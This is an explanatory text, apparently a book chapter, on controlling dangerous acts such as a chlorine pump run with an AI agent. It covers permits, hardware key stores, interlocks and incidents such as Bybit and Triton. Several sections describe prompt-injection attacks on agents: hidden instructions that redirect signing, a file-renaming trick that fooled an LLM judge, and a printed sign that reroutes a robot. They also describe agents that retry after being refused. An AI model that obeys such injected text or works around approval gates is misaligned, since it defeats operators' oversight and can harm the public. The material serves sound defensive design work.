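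### People who approve and machines that hold shares

In many organisations, people approve an act and servers hold the key shares. Suppose the works puts its three shares on three servers, and any two servers sign once the works' database shows that two of the three staff have approved an order. Both rules require two of three, but one counts staff approvals and the other counts servers. If two servers are down, the pump stays off even though all three staff have approved the dose. If a database administrator enters two false approvals, the servers produce a valid signature although nobody approved the order and nobody stole a share.

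*ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026), a payments company's account of its own product, makes the same distinction. It states that meeting the signing threshold never substitutes for an organisation's approval, and that a valid approval doesn't create a signature.

In *Crossroads*, a committee of machines holds the key shares, and its members sign only what a program on a blockchain authorises, an arrangement called *key encumbrance*. Austgen and colleagues prove that users can always withdraw their funds if an attacker controls fewer committee members than the threshold. A larger committee makes the keys harder to steal, but it does not protect against a mistake in the authorising program, because every honest member would follow the same mistaken instruction.

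The works can remove its database as a single point of failure by having staff sign their approvals and having each server check those signatures against public keys stored on that server. An intruder could still obtain a signature by using two approvers' keys to make uncompromised servers sign, or by taking control of two servers and signing without any approvals. The intruder would need both the approvers' keys and the servers only if the pump's controller checked the staff's signatures as well as the servers' signature.

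### Keeping shares away from the agent

A *hardware key store*, such as a smart card, a security chip on a computer's main board or a larger unit for servers, creates a key inside itself and releases only the signatures it computes. Software storage is weaker. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, reviewed three software methods, including vaults that release a key only when a program needs it. All three put the raw key in ordinary memory at some point, where an intruder with enough access can read it.

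At the works, each share should be on a device that its holder controls and that the agent's computer can't reach. No administrator should manage more than one of these devices. A device that supports only ordinary signing commands can hold a separate signing key but can't compute FROST's partial signatures, so the works has to choose its signature scheme before it buys the devices.

A key store prevents an agent from copying a key, but an agent allowed to request signatures can still misuse the key. For example, if an agent follows hidden instructions in an email to sign a different document, its request reaches the key store through a valid session and looks like any other. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a *confused deputy*.

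Sambrook and Sovio built a signing system with five layers. The first two register the agent and give it a short session that records the user's original request and limits the number of signatures. The third uses fixed rules to compare each request with what the operator allowed in advance. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator can register a hash of the exact document to sign, and the system then refuses to sign any other. The fourth layer is a language model that judges whether the request still matches the user's wishes, and the fifth is the key store. If nobody registered a hash, a person must approve the signature.

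The tests used three language models that tend to follow hidden instructions. A fourth model refused almost every attack on its own, so the main results exclude it.

| What the attacker wanted | Attempts | Success without the protective layers | Success with all five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature on a different document | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
| An extra signature before the real task | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
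| The private key itself | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |
| All attacks | 144 | 18.1% | 0% |

For the attacks that sought a signature, the unprotected system still used the key store, with only the other layers switched off. These attacks succeeded in 18 of 108 attempts, so the key store alone didn't prevent misuse. For attacks on the key itself, the comparison system kept the key in an ordinary file, which the protected system didn't have.

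There were no false signatures because of the hash comparison, and this should hold for other models as long as the operator knows the exact document beforehand and the software works. When a coding agent has to write the document itself, the operator can't know it beforehand, so the agent's requests go to a person.

Sambrook and Sovio also tested that case, using a substitute document with an ordinary name. The language model approved all 264 signing requests, and all 132 refusals came from the rule that a person must approve. Nobody answered those requests, so the system treated them as refused. In the matching test of legitimate work, software approved the requests automatically. The experiments therefore show that the system requests a person's decision, but they did not test whether a busy operator would notice the wrong document.

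An attacker could get past the language model by renaming a file. When the user had asked for a signature on "contract.txt", the model blocked every attempt to substitute "appendix_b.txt", but none of the 60 attempts in which the substitute was renamed "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Sambrook and Sovio keep the model to reduce the number of requests that reach people, but don't rely on it for security.

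The main tests used a software imitation of a key store, and the threat model excludes an intruder who controls the operating system's kernel. On a real security chip, one signature took about a third of a second. When 20 agents made requests at once, 67 of 100 requests failed because the chip was so slow that their sessions expired. The delay wouldn't matter at the works, where there is perhaps one high-dose order in a night.

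A less obvious danger is that ordinary programming tools can send requests straight to a key store, bypassing the four layers in front of it. Sambrook and Sovio therefore require separate keys for the agent and for people, and warn against setting up this direct access on any computer where the agent can run commands. A chemist who left a smart card unlocked in one of those computers would create a bypass of this kind. A card reader with its own screen and confirm button would close it, provided the card signed nothing until the chemist pressed the button.

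## Permits that cover one exact act for a short time

A valid signature proves that enough key holders signed a message, but the message determines what they authorised. If the supervisor and the chemist sign "extra chlorine approved", the pump's controller will accept their signatures for any dose at any time. A permit therefore has to state the act in full and include an expiry time.

The water works uses two permits. The first is the dose order, which permits the act once two of the three staff have signed it. The permit server issues the second, which opens the network route to the pump for five minutes. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed mandates that limit AI agents, traces such documents to the capability systems of early computing and to macaroons, which are web tokens with conditions attached.

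### What a permit has to contain

On the night of heavy rain, the agent proposes 3.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre for six hours. At the usual flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the small pump supplies its full 2 kilograms an hour and the large pump has to add 1.5. The staff could sign this order:

| Field | In the dose order | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Act and parameters | Add 1.5 kg of chlorine an hour for six hours | Someone raises the dose after the staff have approved it |
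| Actuator | The large pump's controller, by serial number | The order also starts a pump at another works that trusts the same signers |
| Requester | The agent's interface, by its public key | Anyone who copies the order can present it |
| Expiry | Start between 02:10 and 02:40 on 14 March | Someone keeps the order and uses it on a dry day |
| Single-use number | 4471 | Someone sends the order again before 02:40 and restarts a dose that the staff have just stopped |
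| Policy version | Dosing rules, version 12 | The order still works after the works has lowered its limits |

The expiry limits when the pump may start, and the duration limits how long it runs. If the controller treated 02:40 as the time to stop, the six-hour dose would last half an hour at most.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) tested rules that cover types of action but not their parameters. The rules blocked all 544 benchmark attacks that tried to steal data, because those attacks needed a forbidden combination of actions. Of the 510 attacks that tried to do direct harm, 60.4% succeeded. Each successful attack was a single action of a permitted type, and only a check on its parameters could have distinguished it from a legitimate action.

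The order also depends on the flow, which the table leaves out. If the flow fell to 250 cubic metres an hour, the large pump's 1.5 kilograms alone would add 6 milligrams per litre. The order should therefore include a minimum flow, which the controller checks against its own sensor. In *ZeroGate*, Wang (2026) describes a permit that carries a short code for the state of the world at approval. The gate compares this code with a stored one. Wang warns that the two codes can match while both are out of date, so a fact held only in a remote system may need a fresh query.

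*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends much the same fields for AI agents, and adds one for whether the holder may pass the permission on. At the works, the holder may not pass it on.

A permit can contain a hash of the act instead of the act itself, which keeps it short when the act involves a large file. Everyone who computes the hash must first write the act in the same *canonical form*, with the same order of fields, units and number format. Otherwise "1.5" and "1.50" give different hashes and the controller rejects a valid order. Leaving a field out of the canonical form is more dangerous. Without the duration, a six-hour dose and a six-day dose have the same hash, and one permit covers both. For an order as short as this one, the controller can compare the fields directly as well.

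### Following the order to the pump

The controller receives the signed order together with a command to start. It then works through these steps, and stops if any of them fails:

1. It checks that two of the three staff signed the whole order, and that the serial number in the order is its own.
2. It writes the command it is about to carry out in canonical form, hashes it, and compares the result with the hash in the order.
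3. It sends the requester a fresh random number to sign, which proves that the sender holds the requester's private key.
4. It checks the policy version and the flow.
5. It reads its clock, confirms that nobody has used number 4471, and records the number as used.
6. It closes the starter.

Suppose an intruder on the agent's interface changes 1.5 kilograms an hour to 15 after the supervisor and the chemist have signed. With the small pump running, that would put 17 milligrams in each litre. The hash of the altered command doesn't match the one in the order, so the controller discards the command at step 2. If the intruder replaces the hash in the order too, the staff's signatures no longer match the order and it fails at step 1. The controller also refuses legitimate changes, so a chemist who wants a larger dose has to sign a new order.

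Step 2 works only if the controller itself hashes the command. If a program upstream hashed the approved command and then sent a different one, the check would pass and the pump would still deliver an overdose. Verification therefore belongs at the point of effect, where no other component can change the command between the check and the act. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that makes its decisions on a separate machine from the agent but relies on a hook inside the agent's software to request them. The paper acknowledges that a fully compromised agent can bypass the hook. Wang's test system has a similar weakness. Its storage service checks that a receipt from the gate matches the request, but the gate doesn't sign its receipts, so anyone with the service's access credential could forge one.

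Because the number is recorded before the pump starts, a power cut between steps 5 and 6 leaves the number used up and the pump off, and the staff have to sign again. If the steps were reversed, a power cut could leave the number unrecorded after the pump had started, and the same order would then work twice. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, likewise treats a permit as used even if the tool that used it fails, and it includes a proof that each permit leads to at most one local attempt.

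A single-use number prevents reuse only if every check relies on the same list of used numbers. Wang points out that two regional databases could each accept a copy of the same permit. The serial number in the works' order prevents this between two controllers, but if a technician restored an old backup of the controller, the old list would be restored too, and orders used since the backup would work again if they hadn't expired.

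The number should also identify the order rather than the message that carries it. If the supervisor pressed "send" twice and each message got its own number, the controller would hold two valid orders for two doses. In the formal model of *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), the single-use record identifies the operation, so a repeated message uses up the same record.

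### Clocks and withdrawn permits

Expiry depends on the controller's clock. Anyone who can set the clock back can make an expired permit valid again. If the controller gets its time from a server on the network, that server belongs on the fault tree. A clock that runs fast causes less trouble because permits expire early and the controller fails closed.

An earlier version of Wang's gate read the time before waiting for its database to become free, so a permit could expire during the wait and still pass. Wang changed the gate to read the time after the wait and repeated the experiments.

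The works could avoid using calendar time. When the agent proposes a dose, the controller starts a thirty-minute timer and issues a random number that goes into the order. The controller accepts the order only if it comes back with that number before the timer runs out. A restart clears the timer and cancels the order, so the system fails closed.

Withdrawing a permit early is harder. Suppose the chemist signs and then learns that the sensor was faulty. A controller that verifies orders without contacting anyone will still accept her permit. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a trade-off between offline checking, which makes withdrawal extremely hard or impossible, and online checking, which delays every transaction. One of the paper's compromises is a token that expires after about five minutes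 unless the agent renews it, so a withdrawn token stops working at the next renewal.

For a rare and dangerous act, an online check is worth the delay. The controller can query a server to confirm that the order is still valid, and stay off if it gets no response. Another method puts a counter value in every order, so that raising the controller's own counter cancels all outstanding orders at once. Wang's permits contain such a value, but the system has no automatic way to distribute new values, and a gate with an old value would keep accepting permits the issuer had withdrawn.

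None of this stops a pump that is already running. If the dose began at 02:35 and the chemist withdraws the order at 02:50, they still have to call the pump room and have someone press stop.

### Permits for a network route

The works' other permit controls whether a command can reach the pump. A firewall, a device that blocks or passes network traffic, sits between the controller and the rest of the network. By default it blocks everything addressed to the controller. When the works' log contains an open order, the permit server signs a permit for one sender (the agent's interface), one destination (the large pump's controller) and one period (02:31 to 02:36). The firewall verifies the permit, opens that route and closes it when the permit expires.

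For most of the year, then, the firewall stops an intruder on an office laptop from sending the controller anything. This matters most for old equipment, where a flaw in the controller's software might let a malformed message take it over before it checks any signature. An intruder can use the route only during the five minutes when several members of staff are handling an order.

The firewall can't check whether the dose is appropriate. It filters by address, and if the traffic is encrypted it can't inspect the command, so it can't distinguish 15 kilograms an hour from 1.5. It also can't detect an intruder who controls the permitted sender, or traffic that bypasses it, such as traffic from a laptop plugged into the controller's maintenance socket.

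Many firewalls apply their rules only when a connection opens. A connection opened at 02:35 could then stay open for the rest of the night, even though the permit expired at 02:36. The works has to configure the firewall to cut existing connections when the permit expires, and test that it does.

Research on AI agents has paid little attention to this kind of gate. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) sorted 39 papers by subject and found six on access control and permissions, but only one on controlling outgoing network traffic.

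### Capability tokens for AI agents

Designers of agents that work through software tools usually call a permit a *capability token*. In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao (2026) built a system that issues one for each tool call. In their banking example, an agent that wants to send money must already hold a token for reading the balance and must declare an allowed purpose. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's own request, and not only in a document the agent has read. The agent then gets a token that lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call.

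Suresh and Gao tested the system on two collections of attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

| Benchmark | Model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with it | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
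| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. The goal of some of the remaining attacks was only to make the agent write a misleading reply, which no check on tools can prevent. The others exploited gaps in the policy, where its author had not marked a parameter as sensitive or a source as untrusted. The results therefore depend on how carefully someone writes the policy. Suresh and Gao wrote theirs before the tests and left it unchanged.

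Giving a permit a short lifetime and a call limit was not enough. In a smaller test, a comparison system with only those two limits let eight calls through before its allowance ran out, while AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and completed the legitimate work.

AgentCap's token identifies the action and the account but doesn't contain the amount or the recipient. The system checks the recipient before issuing the token, then relies on its own software to send the same call. This is reasonable under its threat model, which assumes that nobody can tamper with or bypass that software. That assumption may not hold for a pump controller at the far end of a network, so its permit needs to include the action's parameters.

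Muruaga's design goes further by requiring a single-use approval, tied by a hash to the exact action, parameters and session, whenever an action scores above a set level of impact. To test the whole system, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as if the attack had already manipulated the model. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and no attempt to send data out succeeded. Most of this improvement came from rules about forbidden combinations and about the declared task. The tests simulated the human approvals, so they give little evidence about how well approval works.

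Wang tested permits for exact acts most directly, with 4,800 writes to cloud storage. Each permit covered one file's exact contents, and all the stored files matched what the issuer had approved. Preparing permits in advance shortened the last check to about 10 milliseconds in nearly all cases, compared with 25 to 334 milliseconds when the system requested approval on the spot. The whole process took longer on average because the prepared permits waited before use. Wang, who ran the experiments, works for the company behind the system. The experiments did not test whether the facts supporting an approval were still true.

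Subramanian and Sengupta propose a design but report no test results. Their main example is a travel agent whose tokens at first only let it hold seats and rooms. After the user approves the trip, the system revokes those tokens and issues new ones that let it pay.

A refused agent may ask again. In *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), three models proposed changes to a real database through a gate with a limited risk budget. At a low budget, the gate prevented losses with all three, but the models differed in how many more proposals they made after a refusal. A plant whose staff approve orders by hand should limit repeated requests, since each one is another chance for a tired person to say yes.

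*A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, argues that people should authorise a goal, an operating range and a quota of physical resources rather than approve acts one at a time. The works already handles its small pump this way. For the large pump, a range wide enough to be useful would include harmful doses.

### The approval screen is part of the gate

The controller can verify that the command matches the order the staff signed, but not that this order was the one they saw on screen. If a corrupted screen shows 1.5 kilograms an hour while the chemist's device signs an order for 15, the signature and the hash will both be valid.

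Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which supplements the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), requires banks to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to. Any change to either one invalidates the code. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but its introduction mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the code.

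The European Banking Authority says authentication for a batch of payments must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Under that wording, someone could swap two payees' amounts without changing anything the rule protects. The works would have the same problem if it approved a night's total chlorine for several pumps without specifying each pump's share.

Gervais's *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask* applies the payment rule to AI agents. The approval screen should take its critical details from the same structured description that the executing system will enforce. The agent may explain its recommendation, but any change it makes to the details after confirmation must trigger a new decision. At the works, each approver's device should build its display from the order it is about to sign and show the agent's explanation in a separate box. Displaying the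 order's hash would not help, because approvers can't read the dose from it.

In the February 2025 theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, people approved a different transaction from the one they were shown. Bybit kept funds in a wallet that needed at least three people to approve a transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the attackers altered what the signers saw and that the exchange lost more than $1.4 billion. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer. The chief executive, who signed last, said every signer's screen had shown the correct address, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. The transaction they signed replaced the wallet's controlling code, giving the attackers control of the funds.

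Bybit (2025) confirmed that the attacker had deceived the signers into approving a malicious transaction, and said that outside investigators had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. In a report quoted by DL News, the security firm Sygnia traced the cause to the wallet software supplier's infrastructure. The signatures were genuine and matched the transaction that went through, so checking them again would not have stopped it.

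Adding signers would not have helped much either, because they all relied on the same supplier's display. Their signing devices offered a separate view, but according to an account in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved without checking the full details there. The works can reduce this risk by giving the supervisor and the chemist devices that decode the order with software from different suppliers. It should also require a separate form, with more signatures, for any order that changes a gate, and the devices should reject such a change if it is submitted as a routine dose.

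### Approvals signed in advance

Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026 (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*). A five-member security council controlled the exchange's settings, and any two members could approve a change. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that an ordinary Solana transaction expires about 90 seconds after signing. A feature called a *durable nonce* keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. Two members unwittingly signed durable-nonce transactions that transferred control of the exchange.

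In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Drift blamed "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals obtained prior to execution". According to Drift's timeline, reported in ForkLog's *Drift Protocol on Solana Loses $280M*, preparations began on 23 March, when the attacker set up four accounts for delayed transactions, two of them associated with council members. BlockSec reports that the attacker held the signed instructions and then used them in two rapid transactions. Drift had not published a full account when BlockSec wrote its analysis, so some details may change.

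The council's membership changed during those days. Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* reports that a new account for delayed transactions appeared for one of the new council's signers the day before the theft, and that the attacker again had valid approvals from two of the five. The change probably made the earlier approvals useless, much as a new policy version would at the works, but the attacker was still able to collect new ones, which had no expiry either.

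People have good reason to sign in advance, since a key in a safe may take an hour to reach and the works can't always find the chemist in five minutes. Wang's prepared permits also rely on early approval, but each expires within minutes. The works can allow several hours for collecting signatures if the last one has to come from the operator on shift, who sees the complete order again and starts the thirty-minute period for using it. An approval from March would then have no effect in April unless someone on duty confirmed it again.

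## Hardware enables and keys held at the actuator

An intruder who replaces the software in the pump's controller bypasses all of its checks. Whether the motor then stays off depends on how the works has built its hardware enable. The actuator key protects against a weaker intruder, who can send messages to the controller but hasn't altered it.

### Three levels of enable

The cheapest enable is one bit in a *register*, a small piece of memory that controls a circuit. While the bit is 0, the motor drive ignores start commands, and the software sets it to 1 just before a dose. This blocks a start command sent by mistake, for example by an engineer who has addressed the wrong pump, but not an intruder who controls the software and can set the bit with one instruction.

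A *latch* keeps its state until one particular event changes it. Many microcontrollers have lock bits that software can set but only a restart can clear. Suppose the large pump's controller runs a short start-up program before it loads any software that handles network messages. If this program finds no validly signed order in memory, it sets a lock that keeps the pump off until the next restart. An intruder who later takes over the network software can't clear the lock. They could store a false order and force a restart, but the start-up program would check the order's signatures.

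The latch is only as reliable as the start-up program, so the works should keep that program in memory that nobody can rewrite over the network. A separate processor can hold the latch instead. If it accepts only a few fixed messages, an intruder has little to attack, but the fault tree should still include the processor's update channel.

At the third level, a wire or switch carries the power itself, and no instruction can close it.

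| Enable | What can change it | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register bit | Any software with access to the register | Misdirected commands and some programming errors | An intruder in the software, or a fault that sets the bit |
| Latch | A restart, or a separate processor | An intruder who takes over the main software after start-up | Someone who replaces the start-up program or controls the separate processor |
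| Switch in the power line | A person at the switch | Any intruder who has only network access | Someone in the room, or a wire clipped across the contacts |

If the controller's own program energises a relay's coil, an intruder in that program can close the contacts from anywhere, so the relay only looks like a hardware enable.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, used software in place of the hardware interlocks on the older Therac-20. Some of that software was carried over from earlier models. The machine treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger beam at a metal target mounted on a turntable. If the strong beam came on while the target was out of the way, it could kill the patient. On the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam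 off in that situation.

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. In two of the accidents, the operator had corrected the treatment mode within a few seconds, which left the machine set partly for one mode and partly for the other. The earlier Therac-20's software had the same fault, but it only blew fuses and injured nobody because the hardware still withheld the beam.

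Another accident involved a one-byte variable that worked as an enable. The program checked the turntable's position only when the variable was not zero. It added 1 to the variable on each pass instead of setting it to a fixed value, so every 256th pass returned the variable to zero and skipped the check. An operator who pressed the button at that moment could start the beam with the turntable in the wrong place.

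Fixing only these bugs would still have left one program able to supply everything the beam needed. The manufacturer's eventual corrections included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

### Safe torque off in motor drives

A hardware enable can stop a motor without interrupting the main supply. In a 2018 report on drives, DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the drawbacks of interrupting it. The motor can't restart until the drive's internal circuit has recharged, and the inrush of current can wear out the switch contacts.

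The usual drive for an adjustable-speed motor is a *frequency inverter*. It converts the mains supply to direct current, and six power transistors switch that current in a rapid pattern to create the rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. A microprocessor generates the pattern and sends it to the transistors through *optocouplers*, which pass the signal as light so that the two sides have no electrical connection.

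*Safe torque off* (STO) keeps the microprocessor's switching pattern from reaching the transistors, so the microprocessor can go on generating the pattern without moving the motor. In one design that DGUV describes, the first channel cuts off the signals to the three upper transistors and the second cuts off those to the three lower ones. Current has to enter the motor through an upper transistor and leave through a lower one, so either channel can remove the torque by itself.

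Most inverters also have an ordinary "controller enable" input, which is a much weaker safeguard. Switching it off tells the microprocessor to stop generating the pattern, so the stop depends on a single channel through that processor. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related machine controls, grades safety functions from a (lowest) to e (highest). DGUV rates this input b at most and notes that most machine applications need a higher grade.

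STO only removes torque. A spinning motor coasts to a stop, a raised load can fall unless a brake holds it, and the terminals may still carry a dangerous voltage. Two simultaneous transistor faults can also jerk the shaft, by up to half a turn in a motor with one pair of poles. A brief jerk could injure someone with a hand in a press, though it would matter little in a chlorine pump.

If the works fitted such a drive, the technician's key switch could interrupt the STO signal instead of the motor current. *STO safety concept*, a manual from the drive manufacturer SEW-EURODRIVE, describes a similar arrangement, in which an external safety relay disconnects a two-pole, 24-volt input after someone presses an emergency-stop button.

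The two channels protect against a broken part, but they count as only one gate against a person because one turn of the key enables both. If the pump's controller drove both STO inputs from its own outputs, an intruder in its software could also enable both.

The current standard for these drives is IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2016), the second edition of IEC 61800-5-2. It excludes security from its scope. A draft amendment, CENELEC's *EN 61800-5-2:2017/prA1:2026* (2026), would delete that exclusion and refer designers to a separate specification on security in safety controls. Voting on the draft closed on 22 May 2026. Under the 2016 edition, an STO certificate is evidence only about faults, so the works has to assess the risk from intruders separately.

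### Enabling switches on industrial robots

Robot technicians sometimes work within reach of a robot that can move, so they need an enable that lasts only while they hold it, unlike a key switch, which stays where it is left. The *three-position enabling switch*, usually part of the robot's handheld control unit, permits movement only while it is pressed halfway. A startled person may let go or clench their hand, so releasing the switch or squeezing it fully stops the robot. After a full squeeze, the technician has to release the switch completely before it can permit movement again, so relaxing the grip doesn't restart the robot.

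The switch permits movement, but a separate command has to start it. An older DGUV report mentions these switches together with limits on speed and torque and "inching", in which the machine moves only a little at a time. Together these give the technician time to react to a wrong movement, which the switch alone can't prevent while it is in the middle position. The arrangement also depends on nobody taping the switch in that position to rest a tired hand. Nobody could hold such a switch through the works' six-hour dose, but it would suit a two-minute test of the pump with a technician beside it.

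ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the third edition of ISO 10218-1, is the current safety standard for industrial robots. It added cybersecurity requirements, according to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that the selector for the robot's operating mode should lock in each position, for example with a key that can be removed in any of them. A technician can then lock the robot in manual mode and take the key inside the fence.

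For the pump, the works should choose a switch that releases its key only in the off position. A key hanging in the supervisor's office then shows that nobody has left the pump enabled, unless there is a second key.

### The Triton incident

In 2017 intruders were able to reprogram a safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia partly because a key switch was in the wrong position. The plant used Triconex controllers, separate computers that shut down the process in dangerous conditions such as excessive pressure. Each controller had a key switch with several positions, including "run", in which the controller was meant to refuse new programs, and "program", in which it accepted them from the engineering workstation.

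The switch had been left in "program". The intruders had already reached the workstation, so they could load malicious software, later named Triton, over the network. They seem to have made an error, because the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. Investigators looking into the shutdown then found the software.

Someone had left the key switch in the position that allows programming, so it no longer blocked anything. An alarm that sounds whenever the switch isn't in "run" would have made this harder to overlook. Turning the key back afterwards would not have been enough, because analysts found that Triton, once in a controller's memory, could accept the intruders' commands whatever the key's position. The controller's software read the switch as one more input, which made it closer to a register bit than a hardware enable.

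### Why one bit is a weak condition

An enable bit has only two states, so a stray voltage, an output stuck high or a crashed program that fills memory with ones can set it to "go" without any attack. Designers of nuclear weapons faced an extreme form of this problem, because a crashed and burning aircraft might put electricity on almost any wire.

A barrier encloses the critical circuits and shields them from outside energy. A *strong link* is a normally open switch that connects the firing circuits through this barrier only after receiving a particular sequence of events. With 24 events of two kinds, random coin tosses would match the sequence about once in 17 million attempts. One American strong link that allowed repeated attempts used 47 events, lowering the chance per attempt to about one in 140 trillion.

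Electrical interference often repeats itself instead of varying at random like coin tosses. Designers therefore avoid sequences with symmetry or a regular rhythm, and use the two kinds of event about equally often. The sequences weren't secret, since their purpose was to prevent accidents and other mechanisms guarded against deliberate misuse.

A long pattern offers no protection against a fault that releases all of it, so the designers forbid the channel to store the sequence or handle several events at once. A motor drive can't follow that rule because its microprocessor has to generate the complete pulse pattern. DGUV considers the pattern too complex for interference or a broken power component to produce by chance. But a fault at a control input could start the pattern generator and turn the motor. This is one reason to block the pulses separately with Safe Torque Off (STO).

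Programmers can make a similar mistake by replacing the enable bit with a long code word and storing the whole word in one instruction. A malfunctioning program that jumps to that instruction will write the correct word. In the pump's controller, each completed check of an order could instead supply a different part of the word, so that skipping a check would leave it incomplete. Splitting the word this way helps with crashes and programming errors, but an intruder who can rewrite the program can supply the whole word.

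The accident may also damage the switch that is supposed to block it. Weapons therefore have *weak links*, which are parts needed for firing that fail under less heat or stress than the strong links. The two are placed close together so that they are exposed to the same conditions, and the weak link disables the weapon before the strong link can fail. The works could put a thermal fuse beside the pump's key switch, in the same power line, and choose a fuse that melts before the switch's insulation breaks down. A fire in the cabinet would then leave the motor disconnected.

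### Permissive action links

Permissive action links are built into a weapon and require a code. Unlike strong and weak links, they stop a person who has the right equipment and wants to misuse the weapon. Their forerunners were mechanical combination locks, and some later versions split a five-number code between two people.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which allied states partly controlled. The military had long resisted the links, partly because a malfunction might disable warheads in a crisis. The last purely mechanical locks remained in use until 1987.

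A lock deep inside the weapon is hard to bypass, because removing it means taking the weapon apart. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone with enough time and unlimited attempts could try them all. Later links therefore lock after several wrong codes, and some also disable the weapon. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory but couldn't use them, because Russia controlled the codes and command systems they depended on.

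Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, said that the US Strategic Air Command set the codes that unlocked Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it feared that the real codes might not be available when needed. According to Blair, crews confirmed this setting as part of their launch checklists until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. If Blair was right, the locks withheld nothing from the crews for years, because the crews knew the code.

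### Commands that the actuator can recognise

An actuator key authenticates each command individually. At the works, the sealed module uses its copy of the key to compute a *message authentication code*, a short number that depends on the key and on every digit of the command. The controller repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the command if the two numbers differ.

To reject replays, the controller sends the module a fresh random number, called a challenge, and the module includes it in the calculation. A code that an intruder recorded earlier fails because the challenge has changed. If the link is too slow for this exchange, the module can number its commands, and the controller can accept only commands numbered higher than the last one it recorded.

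The controller's copy of the key needs more protection than the staff's public keys, because anyone who extracts it can compute valid codes. Each pump should have a different actuator key, so that a thief who takes apart one controller can't command the other pumps.

### Select-before-operate

Electric utilities have long used another method to catch mistaken commands. In DNP3, a protocol common in power and water systems, a control centre can operate a circuit breaker in two steps, called *select-before-operate*:

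1. The control centre sends a "select" message with the breaker's number and the intended action.
2. The device in the substation checks whether it can carry out the action, repeats the details back and starts a timer.
3. If the details are right, the control centre sends an "operate" message.
4. The device acts only if this message matches the selection and arrives before the timer runs out.

If line noise changes breaker 12 to breaker 13 in the first message, the reply contains the wrong number and the control centre doesn't send the second message. The method also gives an operator a chance to notice a mistake. It doesn't stop an intruder on the network, who can send both messages.

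DNP3 has an optional authentication feature. When a critical command arrives, the device can reply with a challenge and wait for a code computed from the challenge, the command and a shared key. A faster mode includes the code in the command and uses a rising counter to prevent replays. A utility may want to use authentication together with select-before-operate, because a genuine operator with a valid key can still choose the wrong breaker.

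Neither method helps much if the key is stored on the same computer as the program that decides what to do. Suppose the works keeps the pump's actuator key on the computer that runs the AI agent. If a hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to order 15 kilograms of chlorine an hour instead of 1.5, the computer will attach a valid code to the order. It can also send matching "select" and "operate" messages, so requiring both adds no independent decision.

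The same weakness can appear when a utility puts an authentication device in front of an old control computer. A device that adds a code to every command passing through it protects the line beyond, but it also authenticates commands from an intruder on the old computer.

The works' sealed module avoids this because the operator has to confirm each dose on its screen. If someone let the agent's interface confirm doses through software to save time, every command would still carry a valid code, but no person would have to approve it.

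### Two gates for robots run by language models

A robot whose planner is a language model may process signs, speech and documents from strangers, any of which could contain instructions. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. A printed notice tells it to go to Station 103 instead. The new route is free of obstacles, so a check for physical danger would allow it, even though nobody authorised the change.

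In this design, the operator signs a *mission*, a permit that covers a whole task and lists the permitted actions, objects, areas and numerical limits. Software puts each action that the model proposes into a standard format and records where its details came from. An authorisation gate compares the action with the mission, while a separate safety gate checks for physical danger. The robot acts only if both gates accept the action. Text in the camera's view can't replace a signed destination, so changing the destination requires a newly signed mission.

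Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorised but physically safe actions, along with seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone correctly allowed all eighteen, because the unauthorised actions were designed to pass it. With the authorisation gate added, the system blocked the eleven unauthorised actions and still allowed the seven legitimate ones.

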